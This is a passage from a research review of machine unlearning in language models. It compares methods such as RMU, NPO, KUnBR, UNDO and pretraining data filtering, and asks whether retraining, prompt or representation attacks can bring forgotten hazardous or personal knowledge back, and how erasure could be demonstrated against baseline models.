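| NPO | 57.1% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |

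Adding MCU alone to RMU had little effect on the two WMDP sets. CIR accounted for most of the drop in scores, and MCU then lowered them by another three to nine points. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on the other two. Because CIR also avoids shared directions, the results support that general idea more strongly than they support MCU in particular.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of directions matters. With *K* = 32 on cybersecurity, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones. Held-out accuracy was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing the dominant directions gave 31.6%.

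However, the test sets were small, with only about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions held out. A six-point gain on cybersecurity amounts to between two and three questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose *K* by looking at accuracy after retraining, which favours their method. This hardly matters on cybersecurity, where accuracy was between 31.3% and 33.3% for every *K* they report from 2 to 32. But on biology, *K* = 2 gave 36.7%, which is worse than leaving MCU out.

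They also tried an attack on representations, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity on four-fifths of the facts. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, this attack brought held-out accuracy on cybersecurity back to 58.6%. When it had been unlearned by MLP breaking with CIR and MCU, accuracy reached only 28.7%. Ordinary retraining recovered more on this model, 31.6%, although the attack on representations was supposed to be stronger.

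An attacker who has the forgotten material is harder to resist. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes FRP, another method meant to resist relearning, and tests it against attacks, the strongest of which trains on both the forget set and the retain set. After ten passes, the recovery score was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. With enough training, the knowledge came back with every method. Because such an attack trains the model on the answers, it cannot show how much of the recovery was new learning.

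### Erasing the signature of a person

Some requests concern everything a model knows about a person, and a list of facts may not cover it. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, looked for a pattern of activity that marks the person as a subject. Their targets were 11 musical acts, including Beyoncé and Taylor Swift. They recorded a model's internal activity on questions about one of them and on other questions, put the values on a common scale, and took the difference:

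signature = (average activity for the target) − (average activity for other prompts)

At selected layers, they inserted a filter that splits each representation into a part along the signature and a remainder. When the part along the signature is unusually large, by roughly three standard deviations or more, the filter shrinks it and leaves the remainder unchanged. They then trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) to reproduce the filtered model's answers, so that they could remove the filter.

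On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts using nicknames, descriptions, other languages or pressure to answer drew out the targeted knowledge 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. After unlearning, pressing for an answer still worked 34.1% of the time, and asking in other languages worked 32.8% of the time. In a separate test on four of the singers, the score for filling in missing words fell only from 0.788 to 0.601. Some of the knowledge was therefore still accessible without any attack on the weights.

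These are tests of renewal, and Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might recover more. Other studies give good reason to expect this. RMU resisted Pan and Wang's prompts but not Deeb and Roger's retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, prompts and lower numerical precision restored nothing in Yi-6B, while retraining raised its score from 0 to 78.2, close to the original 78.9. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report the same pattern for an output-level method, which makes the model's predictions about the forget set uncertain. It held up well against rewordings, jailbreaks and automatically generated prompts, but weakened when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data.

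The use of LoRA is another reason for doubt, because anyone who can detach the added weights can recover the original model. A method can change a model's internal activity very selectively and still leave every fact in its stored weights.

Mahmood and colleagues did find that the internal trace of the person had weakened. The probability of words associated with the target fell by 95.6% over the first ten tokens of a reply, but by only 30.8% over the first 30. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) used a different measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model, and tested whether it predicts later recovery. Unlearned models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover more of it after retraining (a rank correlation of 0.35) and to need fewer steps to do so (−0.70). A weaker trace is therefore a good sign, but it predicts how many steps relearning takes better than how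 much is recovered, and it did not predict which facts would return.

### Putting blocks of layers back

Mahmood and colleagues chose a direction to suppress, while KUnBR, the method of Guo and colleagues, chooses blocks of layers and unlearns each one inside the original model. If altered layers already suppress an answer, further unlearning has little error to train on, so the layers underneath hardly change. The hidden answers reappear when the block is placed among the original layers, and training can then change the block.

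KUnBR chooses the blocks after a first round of ordinary unlearning by gradient difference. It estimates how involved each layer is with the forget set from the average total size of the layer's gradients. A large gradient shows that changing the layer would affect the answers, but not that the layer stores them. Guo and colleagues leave out the last two layers, whose large gradients they attribute to their role in producing output.

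Guo and colleagues' method underwent the same kind of retraining test as Xiao and colleagues' method. The version without re-insertion is a useful control because it is just gradient difference.

| Held-out accuracy after retraining | Without re-insertion | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | 62.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Years | 68.3% | 36.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, Years | 58.9% | 28.5% |
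| Zephyr-7B, Random Birthdays | 46.5% | 47.1% |

Re-insertion helped in most cases, but both models still scored well above guessing on WMDP, so some of the hazardous knowledge remained. The settings also matter more than Guo and colleagues suggest. When they varied the number of blocks and the share of them treated, held-out accuracy on Years after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%. With several of the poor settings, accuracy was about 25% before retraining, so a developer who picked one would have had no warning.

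### What carries over from the classic models

Directed methods break the assumption that damage is unrelated to the facts it affects, so relearning some facts need not restore others. In their tests on Years, Xiao and colleagues changed only the unlearning method and kept the model, the facts and the number of weights the same. After retraining, the lead of held-out accuracy over guessing was 88% of its original size for NPO and 14% for MLP breaking with CIR and MCU. Neither the number of weights nor the number of facts can explain that difference.

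Slow relearning is weaker evidence of erasure after unlearning aimed at internal representations than after ordinary forgetting. Retraining reverses changes along minor components slowly, so an engineer can slow relearning by making the change there, without removing more information.

These experiments support the idea that facts share storage better than observation alone could. Hinton and Plaut thought that held-out items return because relearning repairs what the items have in common. If so, unlearning that avoids the common part should leave less to repair. This happened when Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions, but not when they removed random ones. The distinction between available and accessible knowledge also still applies, because a model can resist retraining on other facts and still contain the missing ones.

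### What is known about model size

Nearly all the retraining experiments described so far used models with one to nine billion weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or more, and the theory makes no clear prediction for them. In Stone and Jupp's networks, spare weights reduce recovery, which suggests that larger models might store facts further apart. But a shared direction brings facts back regardless of the number of spare weights, and larger models may have more routes to the same fact.

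*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes a larger model than the other retraining tests do. It applies a fixed amount of retraining to unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. On the three smaller models, the methods that looked best before retraining showed the most recovery after it. On Qwen3-32B, a variant of RMU regained about six percentage points, though the paper tentatively classes it as having had practically no effect. When unlearning does so little to begin with, a small recovery is not evidence about whether larger models forget more thoroughly.

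The same amount of retraining may also affect models of different sizes unequally. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that retraining recovered nothing when the learning rate was too low and destroyed the model when it was too high, leaving only a narrow useful range. Because that range can differ between models, Deeb and Roger searched over learning rates, and a comparison of model sizes would have to repeat the search for each model.

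Tests with prompts give no clearer results. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared models of up to at least 13 billion weights and found that larger ones recovered less forgotten Harry Potter knowledge, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 for two unlearning methods. Results across subjects were more mixed. One of the methods had barely worked on the largest models, lowering Llama 2 13B's score on questions about politicians only from 55.5% to 50.6%. Larger models may therefore sometimes recover less knowledge because unlearning removed less of it.

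Mahmood and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, from 3 to 32 billion weights, all stored at reduced precision. They measured the internal trace of the forgotten person relative to that in the original model, so a value above 1 means unlearning strengthened the trace.

| Model family | 3 billion | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.46 | 11.03 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
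| Llama | 3.06 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Mistral | 0.054 | 0.020 | – | – |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never named the person, yet the trace inside it was 11 times as strong as before. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the trace had nearly vanished. Testing only the two smaller Qwen models would have suggested the opposite trend. Llama and Mistral models of about the same size as the 8-billion Qwen model behaved quite differently from it, so model family mattered at least as much as size.

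In Xiao and colleagues' results, accuracy after retraining also varied between models of almost equal size. With the same combination of methods, held-out accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was 24.3% for Gemma 2 9B, 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.4% for Qwen3-8B. A similar difference between a small model from one family and a large model from another would therefore not show that size was the cause.

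Larger models may also be better at inferring a removed fact from the facts they keep, which retraining tests do not measure. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed relations between Harry Potter characters from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out if it knows that they have the same parents. Removing only the target facts left many of them open to this kind of inference. Wang and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but if larger models are better at such inference, a method that removes a fact equally well from a small model and a large one could still leave the large one able to answer. Measuring the effect of size would take several models from one family, with the same facts unlearned to the same degree and the strongest retraining attack found separately for each.

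## Comparing unlearned models with models that never learned the material

When knowledge returns after unlearning, it was probably still in the weights. To show that knowledge is gone, an experimenter also needs to know how a model that never had it behaves. If unlearning has erased the material, relearning it should take as much effort as teaching it to this baseline model, so savings should be about zero. Clearly positive savings suggest that something remains, but clearly negative savings are also a warning, because a model that is harder to teach than the baseline still differs from it. Luo and colleagues' grammar model was slow to relearn rules that it still represented almost perfectly.

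### What a fair comparison needs

If an unlearned model recovers accuracy under attack, that doesn't by itself show that it retained the material, because a model that never learned the material can improve as much or more. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes attacks on image classifiers trained from scratch without one class of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one attack raised their accuracy on the missing class from 0% to as much as 89.4%. Classifiers that had unlearned the class by a method called SCRUB reached at most 65.3% under the same attack.

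A finding of zero savings also needs a margin of error, because even models with the same history differ, as Zhou found with different seeds. The experimenter should measure this variation between baselines and decide in advance how large a difference still counts as equal. Suppose baselines need about 500 steps and vary by up to 50, which gives a margin of 10%. An unlearned model with savings of 4% and a confidence interval from −1% to 9% counts as equal, because the whole interval is within the margin. If the interval runs from −20% to 28%, the same 4% is inconclusive, even though it does not differ significantly from zero.

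In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small language models and trained matched baselines the same way but without the forget set. They screened 820 unlearned models, rejecting any that still predicted the forgotten facts better than comparable facts they had never seen. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were equivalent to models that had never learned the facts, within the normal variation between baselines.

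The baseline must also learn everything in the retain set, because a model may be able to infer the missing facts from it. A model trained without some of TOFU's invented authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the facts about them, compared with about 8 on similar new questions. Yang and Yeung had to reject every unlearned model when they used the new questions as their standard.

One baseline may not suit every model either. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made them unlearn one of the four. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted replies by 14.9 if that dataset had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. They also proved that, for linear models, gradient ascent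 makes the differences between models trained in different orders grow exponentially, so the models cannot both match one baseline. The proof covers methods that use only the forget set. For these methods at least, success on a model with one training history is weak evidence that the method will work on a model with another.

### Identical answers, faster relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether a model that answers like a baseline never trained on the material also relearns it like that baseline. They ran the same experiment with a language and with arithmetic.

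| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the original model | A billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text |
| Training of the baseline | A billion tokens of English | Addition, subtraction and English text |

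The experiment used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. The baseline was the teacher, and the original model was one student. It learned to copy the baseline on both the wanted and the unwanted material until their predictions were almost identical. The original model now handled Korean as if it had never learned it, so no method that works on a model's answers could do much better. A second student copied the same baseline but started from random weights.

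Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the baseline on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point. The student that had previously learned the material relearned it much faster than the baseline at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the baseline. The Korean retraining used about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text used to train the original model.

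This is stronger evidence for savings than Zhou's experiment on Qwen, in which the learned facts were still slightly ahead of the controls when relearning began. Here the two students gave almost the same answers and differed only in the weights they had started from. The experiment does not show which parts of Korean had survived, because a student that still represented Korean characters well but had lost most of its vocabulary would also have relearned the language faster.

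The same problem affects single facts. Some researchers judge unlearning by how closely a model matches a retrained baseline on the questions used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well by this standard still retained the facts. When the wording changed, their loss on these facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them.

### Distilling into a fresh network

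Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues trained a network with random initial weights to imitate an ordinary unlearned model. The original arithmetic model got 87.5% of additions and subtractions right, and 86.8% of multiplications and divisions. Unlearning with MaxEnt, which makes a model's predictions on unwanted material as uncertain as possible, lowered these scores to about 80% and 1.3%. Unlearning with RMU lowered them to 62% and 6.8%.

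The unlearned models all relearned quickly. Their students relearned much more slowly, some nearly as slowly as the baseline. The RMU model's student did less well on arithmetic. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its teacher, because RMU had removed less of the unwanted ability and done more damage to the model's other abilities.

Distillation works better here because it limits how the unwanted knowledge can reach the new weights. A student that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher's predictions and the text used for distillation. After MaxEnt, the language model's loss on Korean was 12.4 nats per token, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 240,000 tokens, so a student could learn very little Korean from its predictions. However, this protection depends on how thoroughly the teacher's outputs have been cleared of the knowledge. If a teacher outputs "1949"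 because the true answer is 1948, its student also learns that clue to the right answer.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + αβ × (random noise)

The weights are unchanged when α is 0 and completely random when α and β are both 1. A larger α made the model slower to relearn but increased the compute needed to repair it. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the baseline did, using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train the baseline.

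Lee and colleagues then tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 2B with UNDO. The model relearned more slowly under seven kinds of attack, and its MMLU score fell by 4.9% on average. But they had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous material, so the result cannot show whether the unlearned model relearned as slowly as one that had never learned it. For this test, they shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. Dividing the weights by 0.75 would reverse the shrinking exactly, so any knowledge the model lost must have been lost during the repair. The repair used text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

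### Filtering out dangerous material before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closest to building a large baseline model that never learned the material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about dangerous biology. They identified that text using key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training without reducing the models' general abilities.

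They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them twice on 24,453 documents, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that turns a model's representations of harmful text away from their original directions.

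The difference was clearest after training on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. Neither model could learn much about the subject from the articles, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have been there already. The filtered models also provide a control that many tests with unrelated text lack.

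When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well despite lacking the knowledge themselves, whereas models with circuit breaking often failed. Missing knowledge alone does not explain why a model fails to use an answer in its prompt, so supplying such passages is a useful extra test for suppression. No protection, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning together with such passages.

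These experiments also show how a model can seem to recover knowledge it never had. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately, so models could not compare the options. An attack on the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but had little success on the second version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

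O'Brien and colleagues released the models and suggest using them to study unlearning. A researcher could unlearn dangerous biology from the unfiltered model, retrain it alongside a filtered one and calculate savings directly. The filtered model would be an imperfect baseline, because a keyword filter misses some dangerous documents and removes many harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate for their fine-tuning attacks, but a fair comparison would require finding the best rate for each model.

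### No change, hidden knowledge and collapse

A model can also resist relearning for reasons that have nothing to do with erasure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* combines a retraining attack with a measure of how unlearning changed the model. For each weight, the measure takes the gradient of the loss on a collection of text, squares it and averages it over the collection. The resulting list of values, *F*, shows how sensitive the model's predictions for that text are to each weight. The shift is

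‖*F* before − *F* after‖ / ‖*F* before‖

A method that affects only the forget set should produce a large shift on that material and a small one on general text. The table covers 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All were made to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity and then given the same amount of retraining.

| Outcome | Methods | Shift on forget set | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
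|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Knowledge hidden and recoverable | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| General collapse | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Six of the models regained almost nothing. Three of them had hardly forgotten anything, so they had little to regain. The other three had lost most of their general ability along with the hazardous knowledge. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token, had risen at least a hundredfold.

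Before retraining, RMU and gradient difference had cut accuracy on the forget set by similar amounts, 48% and 55% respectively. Retraining then raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by at most 1.2 after gradient difference. The smaller recovery may not mean that gradient difference removed more of the facts, because a collapsed model may still contain them and be unable to use them. Deeb and Roger recovered most pretrained facts after gradient difference when they limited the damage to other knowledge and searched for the best learning rate.

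Developers can also avoid collapse to some extent. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) reports that a model can stop reproducing unwanted stories before the quality of its writing breaks down, so a developer who checks the model often could end unlearning between those two points.

Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on the forget set tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). However, a shift could mean that the model lost the knowledge or only that it stopped expressing it. TRIAGE also lacked a baseline model that had never been trained on the material, so some of the accuracy that the five recovering models regained may come from new learning.

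### What each kind of model should show

A fourth possibility is a model deliberately made hard to retrain. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that aims to slow relearning, so slow relearning after its use is not independent evidence of erasure.

The table lists the results expected from each kind of model. The last column is for a further test, in which the experimenter teaches the model something unrelated, such as a set of invented facts, and compares its progress with the baseline's.

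| State of the model | Relearning speed | Held-out facts after retraining on the rest | Changed wording, language or conversation | Learning unrelated new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | Usually faster than the baseline | Often return | Sometimes return | Normal |
| Erased knowledge | Same as the baseline | No better than the baseline | No better than the baseline | Normal |
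| Blocked | Slower than the baseline until an attacker gets around the block | Stay missing while the block holds | May return, since a block on training need not affect prompts | Slow if the block affects all training, otherwise normal |
| Generally damaged | Slow, or no progress | Stay missing at least until general ability returns | Wrong answers, including on retained subjects | Slow or poor |

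The rows describe typical cases, and a model can fit more than one. Blocked and damaged models may both contain hidden knowledge, so readers can't tell from either label whether the facts are gone.

Each test in the table can mislead. A model that still holds the material may relearn it no faster than the baseline if the effort of undoing the suppression cancels out the savings. Held-out facts can stay missing if the method hides each fact separately, and changing the context won't expose hidden knowledge if the suppression works in every context. Normal learning of unrelated material rules out general damage and some blocks, but it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge because it should be intact in both cases.

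To exploit such gaps, Yang and Yeung took models that had learned the invented facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answers to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based on its answers. The subtraction happened to make the right answers about as improbable as they were for the baseline, although the facts were intact. Yang and Yeung note that retraining would expose such a model immediately.

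Using the tests together helps narrow down why a model relearns slowly. If it is also slow to learn unrelated material, the likely cause is general damage or a broad block. If it learns unrelated material normally but takes much longer than the baseline to relearn the forget set, a block or strong suppression is more likely than erasure. Giving the model a passage that contains the answer can then help distinguish these from erasure, because a model whose knowledge was erased should still be able to use the passage.

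### What a failed attack can prove

A model that fits the "erased" row on all four tests might still contain the knowledge. One successful attack disproves erasure, but failed attacks can't prove it, because an untried attack might succeed. For example, a team that had tried only the same-topic questions of Yoon and colleagues could have wrongly reported that the authors' names were gone. A method that suppresses knowledge quickly also doesn't necessarily remove it. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but retraining on same-form questions brought them all back.

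Information theory makes the asymmetry precise. Suppose that a fact has four equally likely answers, so knowing it takes 2 bits of information, and that the attacker's material gives no clue to it. If an attack gets a fraction *a* of such facts right, the average information left in the weights per fact is at least

2 − *h*(*a*) − (1 − *a*) × log₂ 3

where *h*(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*). This is an application of Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. An accuracy of 100% proves that all 2 bits remain, and 55% proves that at least 0.29 bits do. An accuracy of 25%, the level of guessing, proves only that at least 0 bits remain, which is true of every model.

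Measurements of a model's internal activity have a similar limit. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) say that a model trained without the subject would be the ideal comparison but is too expensive. They instead used questions about invented authors, whom no model could know. For each question, they measured how the model's activity changed when they removed the identifying details. The changes pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but were scattered for the invented authors. This separated the two subjects in all ten models, but the 100 questions about invented authors covered at least five different people, which may explain some of the scatter.

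After unlearning, models with more scattered activity recovered less when the prompt included worked examples (a rank correlation of −0.51). But the direction of this correlation depended on the type of attack, so the measure cannot be used to confirm erasure either.

A failed attack still helps show how much an attacker would need, since it suggests that one with the same data, methods and computing power would probably do no better. O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that 10,000 steps is not many. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs (specialised chips for training AI), and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

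How much this comparison matters depends on the reason for unlearning. If the aim is to prevent misuse, savings close to zero may be enough, because an attacker would gain little by starting from the unlearned model instead of one that never learned the subject. But when unlearning is meant to protect someone's home address, it has failed if anyone recovers the address even once, however long that takes.

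The best evidence of erasure combines failed attacks with a record of how the weights were trained. If a network started from random weights, and neither its training text nor its teacher's predictions contained any clue to a fact, the network could not have learned that fact. This argument covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on checking the text and predictions thoroughly. A developer who only adjusts the original weights has to show instead that the adjustment destroyed information those weights certainly contained.
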